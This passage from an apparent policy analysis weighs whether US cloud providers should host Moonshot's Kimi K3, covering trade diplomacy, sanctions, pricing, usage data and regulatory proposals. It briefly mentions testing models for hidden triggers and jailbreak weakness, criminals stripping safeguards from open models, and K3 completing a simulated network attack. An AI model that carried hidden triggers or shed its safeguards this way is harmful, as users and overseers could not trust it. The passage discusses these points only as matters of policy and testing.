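Moonshot was probably not among the approved companies. In July 2026, an administration official described the discussions about listing it as preliminary, which would be odd if the committee had voted the year before.

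China's Foreign Ministry responded to the Reuters report by repeating its opposition to the Entity List. But *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026), in the state-run Global Times, quoted an expert who called the pause, if true, "a positive signal" for relations.

### What China can do in return

Kessler's reluctance began around the time of a trade truce between the US and China. In November 2025, after Trump met Xi in South Korea, China agreed to remove its export controls on rare earths and stop retaliating against American chipmakers, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025). Rare earths are metals used in motors, missiles and electronics, and China refines most of the world's supply. China could restore those controls if the truce failed.

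As a concession in the same truce, the United States suspended for a year the Entity List rule on companies at least half owned by listed ones. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) has since extended the suspension from November 9, 2026 to January 10, 2027. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the trade truce runs until the same day. The matching dates are good evidence that the two governments bargain over how far the list reaches, though they don't show that anyone has bargained over Moonshot.

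China has also shown that it will retaliate against measures much milder than an Entity List designation. On June 22, five days after the DeepSeek report, it barred exporters from supplying ten American companies with dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. Global Times' *China adds 10 US entities to export control list* (2026) says the ban also applies to people outside China who pass on Chinese-made items. China's Commerce Ministry called the ban a response to an expanded American list of Chinese "military-industrial" companies. This was apparently the Pentagon's list, which mainly affects defence contracts and doesn't stop ordinary trade.

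The ten included defence suppliers such as Oshkosh Defense and L3Harris Maritime Services, the drone makers Red Cat and Teal Drones, and two companies trying to build an American rare-earth industry, MP Materials and USA Rare Earth. None was a cloud company or an AI developer. China might choose different targets if the United States blacklisted one of China's best-known AI companies. American technology companies that do business in China would be obvious candidates.

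These risks make threatening to list Moonshot more attractive than listing it. While the threat stands, some American customers may avoid K3, and officials keep a concession to offer Beijing. Listing the company would give China a reason to retaliate, but it wouldn't recall the published weights and probably wouldn't stop Amazon's payments.

### What Trump and Xi agreed on AI

Xi visited Washington from September 23 to 25, the week after Amazon began selling K3. The two governments announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due in November. The White House calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, and says both leaders agreed to use that term. The Chinese list of outcomes, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), still calls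 it AI.

The channel could be useful in a crisis, but the governments announced very little about how it would work. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it wasn't clear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. Stan (2026) reported in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that American officials had proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security. It is unclear whether a criminal's use of a downloaded Chinese model would count, as in the South Korean bank breaches that came to light days later. Kratsios, who had accused Moonshot two months earlier, supported the dialogue but wrote that it must not "drift toward global governance".

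None of the eight summit outcomes reported by Xinhua concerns Chinese models or company listings. The fifth comes closest because it extends the results of earlier trade talks, which seem to include the suspension of the rule on subsidiaries. The White House's announcement on AI covers the dialogue, the channel and the name. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* described the summit as producing no major breakthroughs.

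The leaders met again for about an hour in Shenzhen on November 19. They agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), which gives no details. The next day, Bessent said they had also agreed that humans should always be involved in major military actions. The Chinese account in Xiong (2026), *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, is vaguer. It reports that Xi called for more communication about AI's security risks and for AI to remain under human control, but it doesn't mention military decisions, Moonshot or the Entity List.

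Bessent said in an interview after the meeting that American labs had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He was describing competition between the two countries, and didn't say that Trump had raised the models with Xi.

### Have the talks protected Moonshot?

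No official has said that the administration spared Moonshot for the sake of the talks. The argument that it did is based on how officials have treated similar companies. They reportedly shelved the DeepSeek listing to avoid friction, and in November they were discussing a website disclosure rule for users of Chinese AI partly because it was less likely to anger Beijing. Blacklisting Moonshot at any time between July and November would also have come shortly before or after a meeting with Xi.

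Yet the administration was willing to annoy Beijing over chips. It announced its rule on remote access to advanced chips three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, and the rule took effect on the day of the meeting. That month, officials also added an Alibaba subsidiary, Megaspeed and five other companies to the Entity List. Bessent said after the summit that Nvidia's H200 was still the best chip China could buy under licence, because Trump had taken a "very firm line".

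Officials may prefer measures that don't single out a prominent company in China, which would explain both patterns. The chip rule applies to every Chinese-headquartered firm, and the seven listed companies were in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Listing Moonshot would single out a Beijing company backed by Alibaba and Tencent, during a public argument about whether it stole American technology. This explanation is a guess about motives, but it fits the chip rule better than the idea that diplomacy has stopped all action against Chinese AI.

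Other possible reasons for the delay have little to do with Beijing. Commerce may still be investigating Moonshot's access to chips, and it took more than two years to list Megaspeed. American companies that use cheap Chinese models have objected to restrictions. The government may also doubt that its evidence on Fable would withstand scrutiny if it had to publish it. Diplomacy has probably contributed to the delay, but no public evidence shows that it was decisive.

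The dispute over Moonshot doesn't seem to have stopped the AI talks either. In July, *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk* (Yu, 2026) described it as a threat to cooperation, but the governments announced their dialogue two months later.

Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where they may decide what happens to the truce after January 10. George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, told Ng that farm trade was easier to advance than AI or chip controls. If he is right, the leaders may extend the truce without settling anything about Chinese models. If the truce broke down, the US would have one less reason to hold back, and a cloud that had signed with Moonshot could face a listing even if neither company had done anything new.

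### Could Beijing withhold the next Kimi?

The Chinese government may interfere with American hosting. In July, Uren described emerging reports that Beijing was considering export restrictions on AI technology, including open-weight models. The November report by the two House chairmen also says Beijing has considered limiting foreign access. Neither source describes a draft rule or gives a possible date for one. Moonshot published K3's weights three days after Uren's article and K3.1 Pro's in November, so it evidently could still release its best models then.

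Openness has helped Chinese developers find users abroad. Zixuan Li, Zhipu's director of product, told the newsletter ChinaTalk in November 2025 that it was "necessary to be open right now for people to use our models". Uren doubts that the Chinese government will remain comfortable with this openness as the models get better at hacking. The South Korean breaches have since strengthened his argument, because the attacker used two Chinese models. Beijing may also want to keep its developers' best work away from foreign competitors.

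Beijing could add the weights of advanced models to its list of technologies that need permission for export. It added content-recommendation algorithms to that list in 2020, which gave it a say in any sale of TikTok. The effect on an American cloud would depend on the form of the restriction.

| What Beijing might require | What an American cloud could still get |
|---|---|
| A review before weights go online | The new model, but later |
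| A licence for each foreign recipient | A private copy, if officials approved it |
| Foreign access only through Moonshot's own service | No new model to run itself |
| No foreign access at all | Only the versions already published |

Amazon could keep running K3 under any of these rules, because it already has the weights. K3.1 Pro is also public, though Amazon may still need Moonshot's agreement to sell it. But these models would soon be outdated. K3 was Moonshot's best model for only about three months, and customers who pay for a strong, cheap model would start to leave once better ones were available elsewhere. A promise of updates in the hosting contract wouldn't help much if Chinese law prevented Moonshot from providing them.

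The restrictions in the second and third rows would also create security problems. If Moonshot supplied weights only to licensed recipients, outside researchers could no longer download them for testing, and customers would have to rely on the cloud provider's own checks. If Moonshot offered new models only through its own service, Americans who wanted the latest version would have to send it their prompts, losing the main security benefit of American hosting.

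US policy may slow updates to Kimi before Chinese policy does. Moonshot usually releases a major model about every six months, but it expects to need at least twice as long if it loses access to chips abroad, according to unnamed sources cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). K3 came out in July 2026, so its successor might arrive in the second half of 2027 instead of around January.

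The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips* reported, citing two people, that Moonshot dropped plans to use Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre in the week the new chip rule came out. Officials had taken away a large amount of computing power without putting Moonshot on any list.

Moonshot may also find it harder to learn from American models. The Business Times' sources said that better defences against distillation had helped delay GLM-5.5, the next large model from Moonshot's rival Zhipu. If Moonshot relies on Claude's answers as heavily as American officials allege, its next model should be delayed too. A release on schedule and of similar quality would be some evidence that it relies on them less than alleged.

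### How Chinese state media presented the talks

Chinese state media welcomed the hosting negotiations. *US cloud giants in talks to host China's Kimi K3* (2026), a Global Times article that People's Daily Online ran on September 1, presented the cloud companies' interest as proof that American business disagreed with Washington. Tian Feng, a former head of the research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, said a deal would bring a Chinese model into mainstream American sales channels "as a rule-setter" for the first time.

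Large clouds carry models from many developers because customers like to switch, and Moonshot's licence required them to reach an agreement before selling K3. Their willingness to share revenue therefore did not prove K3's "irreplaceable value", as Liu Gang, an economist at a Chinese AI strategy institute, said it did.

The article is partly promotional, but it does mention the unresolved terms and the American accusations of theft, which it calls groundless. It also cites American reports that nearly 200 US start-ups had asked their government not to cut off access to Chinese open models. It doesn't mention that Beijing might cut off access itself.

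State media probably would not have praised the talks this way if the leadership had already decided to forbid such deals. But the praise could hurt Moonshot in Washington. The House chairmen argue that China releases open models to make other countries dependent on them, and they could quote Tian's remark about rule-setting to support that argument.

### What a US designation would do to the Hong Kong listing

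Moonshot is preparing to sell shares in Hong Kong, and a US designation could reduce the proceeds by more than the company would lose in American cloud revenue. If Moonshot sold a tenth of the company at its May valuation of $20 billion, it would raise $2 billion. If a designation made investors pay a quarter less, it would raise $500 million less. American clouds would have to sell almost $1.7 billion worth of K3 for Moonshot to earn that much from a 30 percent share of the sales.

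The damage to Moonshot would depend on the type of designation. An Entity List designation doesn't stop Americans from buying a company's shares. Zhipu went public in Hong Kong in January 2026, a year after Commerce added it to the Entity List. Moonshot could probably also go public after being added, though investors would worry about its chip supply and might expect harsher measures to follow.

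An investment ban would be worse for Moonshot. In December 2021, Treasury added SenseTime to a list of Chinese companies whose shares Americans may not buy, when the company was about to go public in Hong Kong. SenseTime postponed the offering, excluded American investors and completed it by the end of the month. Moonshot could also try to replace American money with Chinese money, but it might have to accept a lower price.

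Blocking sanctions could stop Moonshot's share sale. International banks that deal in dollars would be very unlikely to help a blocked company sell shares, and American funds couldn't buy them. Moonshot might still raise money privately in China, but its early investors would find it much harder to sell their stakes.

Moonshot therefore has a strong reason to avoid provoking Washington before the share sale. For example, it might accept a hosting contract that gave it only monthly billing totals, because a scandal over American customers' data would hurt it far more than losing revenue from a few undercounted tokens. It also has to stay on good terms with Beijing, since Chinese companies must register overseas share sales, including those in Hong Kong, with China's securities regulator. If the Chinese government asked Moonshot to keep its next model in China, the company would find it hard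 to refuse.

The listing may also reveal more about the Amazon deal. Hong Kong prospectuses normally show how much of a company's revenue comes from its five largest customers, though often under labels such as "Customer A". If Amazon is one of the five, investors could get the first public indication of what K3 earns on an American cloud.

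## Should American clouds be allowed to host Kimi K3?

Most of the debate merges two separate questions, whether Americans should use K3 and whether American money should go to Moonshot. The security case for barring clouds from running K3 is fairly weak, because the weights are public and an American host protects customers' data better than Moonshot's own service does. The case against paying Moonshot is stronger, but it depends on the accusations of copying. Both sides exaggerate the commercial stakes. By late November 2026, K3 cost more per token than some newer American models, and only a small minority of American businesses appeared to use Chinese models.

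### The case against hosting

Chris McGuire, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, wants the Commerce Department to prohibit American clouds from serving any Chinese model. In *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, he told the council's president, Michael Froman, that the United States had already banned Chinese cars, robots and routers on security grounds. He thinks models should be treated the same way because they are becoming the main source of the world's code, including the code inside cars and routers. McGuire says an American company could in theory retrain a Chinese model to remove a dangerous behavior, but could not know whether the retraining had worked.

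McGuire also wants to stop Chinese developers from profiting by distillation. American companies spend billions of dollars training their best models, and he fears they won't be able to justify it if competitors can copy the results for free. Since Washington probably can't prevent all distillation, he would make it harder for the distillers to sell their models worldwide. K3 is vulnerable to this because it runs only on powerful chips, nearly all of them from American companies. He would use export controls to forbid anyone, anywhere, from running a Chinese model on those chips. That would be much harder to enforce than a ban on three clouds, because an operator can load K3 onto a chip years after buying it.

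VOA's *Moonshot AI Reportedly in Talks to Enter U.S. Big Three Cloud Platforms* (2026) described a related worry that the clouds would give revenue and worldwide distribution to a company American officials were investigating. The revenue might be modest at first. Moonshot's annual recurring revenue was just over $200 million in May, and if it received 30 percent of sales, the clouds would have to sell about $670 million of K3 a year to double that. Kratsios and Bessent, the officials who accused Moonshot most publicly, have not called for a hosting ban, but the sanctions Bessent threatened could end the clouds' payments to Moonshot.

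Others fear dependence on Chinese models. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a staff paper for a congressional commission on China, describes a cycle in which cheap, open Chinese models attract developers abroad, whose work improves the models and attracts more developers. By March, developers had published more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen on Hugging Face. According to *The ATOM Report* (2026), Chinese open models had passed American ones in total downloads by August 2025 and later led by more than 400 million. The concern about dependence applies more to a company that has retrained K3 for its own work than to one that pays for it by the token and can switch models in days.

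Hosting Kimi K3 may also hurt American companies that publish open models. They give away the weights and have to earn money in other ways, such as hosting or support, so a strong Chinese model on Amazon's cloud competes for the same customers.

### The case for hosting

In TechCentral.ie's *Trump administration under pressure from all sides over Chinese AI surge* (2026), Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says American companies should "absolutely" be allowed to use Chinese models, which run on Nvidia's chips, because the models are excellent.

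David Sacks, a White House adviser who used to run its AI policy, has been less consistent in tone. On July 17 he called K3's top ranking for building web interfaces "concerning", according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). Within a week he wrote that "the Kimi Panic needs to stop". Both times he concluded that Washington should regulate American AI lightly. His main argument against restricting Chinese models is that doing so would hand the market to a few closed American labs.

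Start-ups have the most direct interest in this argument. A group of 179 wrote to the administration on July 22 that denying them foreign models would be "a tax on intelligence". Suhail Doshi, who founded the AI company Particle, made the same point in a remark quoted in The Week's *AI*: "We're all going to have to spend money on Anthropic."

Supporters of hosting can also argue that a ban would make Americans less safe by sending some of Amazon's customers to Moonshot's own service. McGuire's plan would address this by barring businesses from using that service too. But it would still leave foreign hosts and private copies available, which American officials can't easily supervise.

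Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also opposes a ban, writing in a company statement on the uproar over K3 that he did not think it useful to bar American companies from using Chinese open models. His greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI and use it for war or repression. It could do so without releasing the model. He also worries about criminals, but wrote that "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". He wants tighter chip controls, action against large-scale distillation and compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models.

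Amodei was defending himself against accusations of protectionism, so he had a reason to sound generous. But his opposition to a ban is hard to dismiss, because Anthropic says Moonshot copied its models, and Anthropic would probably gain customers from a ban. He wrote a month before news of the revenue-sharing talks and did not discuss payments to Moonshot.

In *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution explains why the dispute is so heated but doesn't say whether clouds should host K3. He estimates that users of Chinese models get "something like 90%" of an American model's capabilities at a fraction of the cost, which threatens the business plans of OpenAI and Anthropic. The 90% figure is his impression rather than a measurement. Chan considers distillation a real problem but thinks copying alone can't explain how close K3 is to the best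 American models. If he is right, Moonshot would remain a serious competitor even if Anthropic blocked every fraudulent account.

### What the industry letter says about K3

The technology industry's best-known contribution to the debate is Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated July 24, though some accounts give July 27. More than 270 organisations had signed it by August 3, including Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Nvidia, OpenAI and DoorDash, but not Anthropic. CrowdStrike, whose researchers had found insecure code in DeepSeek's output, also signed.

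The letter argues that open models reduce costs, let customers control their own data and help defenders keep up with hackers. It accepts that nobody can recall published weights, but asks the government to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". Amodei agrees with much of it but doubts that wide access helps defenders more than attackers, especially in biology, where a virus might spread long before anyone could make a vaccine.

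The letter never mentions China, Moonshot or K3. Google and Nvidia publish open models, and a company could sign with only American models in mind. A signatory could also support sanctions on Moonshot, because the letter says "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models" deserve targeted legal and commercial remedies. The start-ups' letter is better evidence of support for Chinese models, since it is explicitly about foreign models. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban* seems to treat the two letters as one.

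The coding company Replit signed Microsoft's letter, and its president, Michele Catasta, told Fortune (2026) that a ban would set an awful precedent. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, has objected more specifically that it is unclear how a ban would treat a Chinese model that an American start-up had improved, or one that a company ran on its own servers.

### How much money does K3 save?

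K3 looked cheaper in July than it does now, and the saving was never as large as list prices suggested. CEPA, another think tank, put K3's price at half that of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is roughly right per token, but models need different numbers of tokens to do the same job. In tests by Artificial Analysis (2026), K3 cost $0.94 per task and GPT-5.6 Sol cost $1.04, a saving of about 10 percent. K3 cost about half as much as Claude Opus 4.8, at $1.80, but far more than two other Chinese models, GLM-5.2 at $0.32 and DeepSeek V4 Pro at $0.04.

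American prices have since fallen. *Kimi K3 pricing vs the frontier* (2026), a guide from the billing software company Solvimon, gives these prices for November 25. It lists K3.1 Pro's weights as announced but not yet released, although TechNode reported that Moonshot had released them by November 5.

| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | 30 million tokens of each | Public weights? |
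|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra | $8.00 | $40.00 | $1,440 | No |
| Kimi K3 | $3.00 | $15.00 | $540 | Yes |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | $2.00 | $10.00 | $360 | Yes, by November 5 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2.00 | $10.00 | $360 | No |
| Mistral Large 4 (French) | $0.70 | $2.10 | $84 | Yes |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, off-peak | $0.66 | $1.98 | $79 | Yes |

K3 now costs 50 percent more per token than GPT-6.2 Sol, a later version of a model that Moonshot rated above K3. K3.1 Pro costs the same as GPT-6.2 Sol. A business that only wants cheap, competent answers no longer has much reason to choose K3 or K3.1 Pro over an American model.

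Competition from K3 may have helped bring American prices down. Solvimon notes that after K3's launch, Anthropic cancelled a planned price rise for one model and priced the next version of Opus 20 percent lower, while OpenAI charged 60 percent less for input to GPT-6 Sol than it had initially charged for GPT-5.6 Sol. But prices had been falling since March, four months before K3 launched, so K3 can explain only part of the drop. If Chinese models did help lower prices, that is a better argument for hosting K3 than K3's own price, because even customers who never use Chinese models have saved money, and a ban would remove some of the pressure on American labs.

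The revenue share weakens the price argument. When many companies can host the same free model, they usually undercut one another until the price nears the cost of running it. On the day Moonshot released K3's weights, seven providers offered the model on the marketplace OpenRouter, and Willison found that most charged exactly what Moonshot did. At a 30 percent share, a host that sells a million output tokens for $15 owes Moonshot $4.50. The host has to recover that from its customers, who then save less than they should from open weights.

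### How many American businesses use Chinese models?

The best figures on spending come from Ramp, which manages business expenses and can see what its customers buy. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reported that in August, 6.4 percent of the businesses that spent money on AI paid for platforms that offer many developers' models, including Chinese ones, up from 4.5 percent in January. Businesses paying for these platforms made up 3.6 percent of all businesses on Ramp, compared with 43.8 percent that paid Anthropic and 39.8 percent that paid OpenAI.

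Ramp thinks the true figure for open models is lower, because these platforms also sell closed models. But it could be higher, because Ramp's measure would miss Airbnb running Qwen on its own servers, or a business that bought K3 from Amazon as part of a larger cloud bill.

The businesses that use these platforms spend unusually heavily on AI. According to Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs*, their median spending in June was $248 per employee, about 23 times that of the typical business that pays for AI. Of these businesses, 96.4 percent also paid OpenAI or Anthropic, so most seem to use open models alongside American ones.

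Chinese models look far more popular by other measures. In July they held the top five places on OpenRouter by weekly tokens, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). But OpenRouter attracts developers who compare models, and a few heavily used programs can use more tokens than thousands of ordinary offices.

Some companies have also moved particular tasks away from American models, which Ramp's count of paying customers wouldn't show. *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (Nolan, 2026) describes two examples. Thomson Reuters built a model from Qwen to review documents, a task it had given to Claude. Harvey, a legal software company that OpenAI has backed, trained K3 further to make its own model, Tenet. Harvey says Tenet beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at complex legal work.

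The low figures suggest American business does not yet depend on Chinese models. Supporters of limits could reasonably say this is the best time to act, since a ban would disrupt little now but might disrupt much more in three years. But low use also means Moonshot probably earns little from American customers, so a ban would do it less harm than either side tends to assume.

### Could an American open model replace K3?

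No American open-weight model seems to have caught up with K3 by early December 2026. In June, before K3 came out, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra became the best American open model with 48 points on Artificial Analysis's index, according to OODA Loop's *Nvidia’s Nemotron 3 Ultra becomes the smartest open US model*. It was ahead of Google's Gemma 4 (39) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b (33) but behind Moonshot's older Kimi K2.6 (54).

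Thinking Machines released Inkling in July, a day before Moonshot announced K3. Inkling scored higher than other American open models on Artificial Analysis's test of factual knowledge, but lower than the leading open models overall. Inkling 2 Mini, which the company released in November, is a small model that performs well for the computing power it needs, so it does not compete directly with K3. Nolan wrote in August that recent American releases had generally not matched K3's size or its appeal to developers.

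A hosting ban would therefore affect some K3 users more than others. An insurer that buys summaries by the token could switch to GPT-6.2 Sol and pay less. Harvey could not replace K3 so easily, because it needs weights it can retrain and no American developer offers any as good. A ban limited to clouds' ready-made services might not affect Harvey, since it could rent machines and load the weights itself, but McGuire's chip rule would prevent that.

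A ban might bring some customers to American developers of open models, but it wouldn't improve their models. Some of these developers also use Chinese models in their own work. Thinking Machines, for example, used Kimi K2.5 to generate training data. The industry letter asks the government for more computing power for start-ups and researchers. That would help these developers more directly than a ban, without requiring anyone to stop using K3.

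### What the clouds stand to gain

Microsoft, Amazon and Google sell computing power, and all three own stakes in companies that compete with Moonshot. Microsoft owned about 27 percent of OpenAI after its restructuring in October 2025. Amazon had committed $8 billion to Anthropic by late 2024, and Google owned about 14 percent of Anthropic in early 2025. These stakes have probably changed since, because both labs have raised much more money.

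The three cloud companies benefit from almost any popular model. Morningstar's *Kimi 3.0 Might Be a DeepSeek Moment* argued that investors were wrong to sell their shares after K3's launch, because cheaper AI increases demand for computing. A business that switched entirely to open models would still need somewhere to run them and store its data. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) found that, across the industry, companies that sell chips and infrastructure tend to favour open models, while the closed labs are more sceptical. However, OpenAI signed the industry letter, so this pattern doesn't predict every company's position.

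As shareholders in the labs, the clouds would directly lose only a small amount if K3 took the labs' customers. Suppose customers of a cloud that owns 14 percent of Anthropic moved $100 million of spending from Claude to K3. At Moonshot's full asking price, the cloud would pay Moonshot $30 million and keep $70 million for costs and profit. If Anthropic would have made a $20 million profit on those sales, the cloud's share of the lost profit would be $2.8 million. The cloud would care more about how much it had been earning from hosting Claude, which the companies don't publish. It might also worry that slower growth at Anthropic would reduce the value of its stake.

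Amazon is selling K3 despite its investment in Anthropic, so it presumably expects to gain more than it loses. Offering K3 also strengthens a cloud's position in negotiations with the American labs, since it can point customers to an alternative. But the clouds' willingness to host K3 is little evidence that hosting is good for the country, because they receive the income while much of the risk is to their customers and to national security.

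Morningstar's analysts also thought it increasingly unlikely that Washington would let Western businesses rely mainly on Chinese open models. McGuire predicted in the summer that within a year the government would ban Chinese models or stop American clouds from serving them. A cloud provider that shares these expectations may still want K3 now, but it would avoid committing to several years of minimum payments to Moonshot.

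### Two proposals between a ban and free access

Just Security, a law and policy journal, has published two plans that would let clouds host Chinese models under certain conditions. *Regulate, Don't Ban* would require every sufficiently capable model, American or Chinese, to pass tests for cyberattack, bioweapon and loss-of-control risks before entering the US market. A cloud could offer K3 if it passed, but testing would continue, and the cloud would have to withdraw the model if it later failed. The plan would not restrict payments to Moonshot and would leave complaints about copying to the International Trade Commission.

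The plan treats companies equally, and China could hardly call it unfair because it already screens models before they are released there. But the article leaves the details of testing for later, and different choices could produce opposite results. K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. If examiners first removed a model's safeguards, as criminals can with any open model, the best American open models might fail along with K3. If they tested K3 behind Amazon's filters, Amazon's version might pass while the downloadable version remained just as dangerous.

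*Test, Standardize, Restrict*, a Just Security article by a former head of AI diplomacy at the State Department, goes further. It proposes that the government publish tests of Chinese models within days of their release and use the results to write standards for clouds and software companies. A host that adopted the standards would check each model for hidden triggers, weak resistance to jailbreaks and hijacking, and political alignment with a foreign adversary. The article estimates that the government's part of the testing would cost $60 million a year.

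Even voluntary checks would change how clouds treat Chinese models. According to the article, Microsoft is the only major provider that has publicly claimed to have tested one itself, DeepSeek-R1. Amazon and Google have made no such claim. Microsoft now states in its documentation that models it doesn't sell directly "have not been evaluated by Microsoft" and leaves testing to customers.

The Commerce Department would then restrict models under its supply-chain rules, and the article suggests two ways to do this. It could write a rule for a whole category of technology, as it did for Chinese internet-connected cars in January 2025, and use test results to decide which models and uses to restrict. Or it could ban one company's products because of the company's ties to Chinese security services, much as it banned Kaspersky's. Under such a ban, hosting K3 could be illegal even if the model passed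 every test. The article also urges Treasury to sanction companies that distil American models, which would stop Amazon's payments regardless of the test results.

The political test is the weakest part of this plan. Few Chinese models could pass it, given China's rules for releasing models. Cloud companies could fairly use such a test to warn customers, but a government ban based on it would raise First Amendment problems.

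Neither article proposes requiring a cloud to publish what data its contract lets Moonshot see. The second comes close. Nine days before the talks became public, it warned that a cloud would have to make a deal with Moonshot "on terms that customers might never see". Amazon has since begun selling K3 without publishing any terms. Requiring Amazon to disclose the data clauses would cost almost nothing, and customers would learn more about their own risk from those clauses than from a label saying the model is Chinese.

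### Allowing the model but not the payment

These positions look less alike, or less opposed, when the model and the money are considered separately.

| Who | May a cloud run K3? | May it pay Moonshot? |
|---|---|---|
| McGuire | No | No |
| *Test, Standardize, Restrict* | Yes, unless Commerce restricts it | No, if Treasury sanctions Moonshot |
| *Regulate, Don't Ban* | Yes, if it passes the tests | Apparently yes |
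| Amodei | Yes, with compulsory testing | Not stated |
| Huang | Yes | Not stated |

The complaints about theft and about funding a competitor's next model mainly concern the payments to Moonshot. If Amazon ran K3 without paying for it, Moonshot would earn nothing from those customers. The complaints about insecure code, dependence and lost business for American developers concern the model itself. Withholding Moonshot's share wouldn't fix any of those problems, and it could take more business from American developers by letting clouds sell K3 at a lower price.

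Someone who believes Moonshot copied Claude could therefore support letting Amazon keep hosting K3 while blocking its payments to Moonshot, perhaps by directing them into a frozen account. This would be awkward to defend, because the government would be accusing Moonshot of taking American work without permission while letting an American company violate Moonshot's licence. To justify that, officials would need to publish much better evidence than they have so far. Moonshot would also have less reason to publish its next model, which McGuire would welcome but Harvey would not.

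Someone might also think the theft is unproven and see nothing wrong with paying a Chinese company for software, but still oppose using K3 for at least some work, such as writing code for a power station. That person would oppose sanctions on Moonshot but could support the House chairmen's proposal to keep Chinese models out of high-risk infrastructure work.
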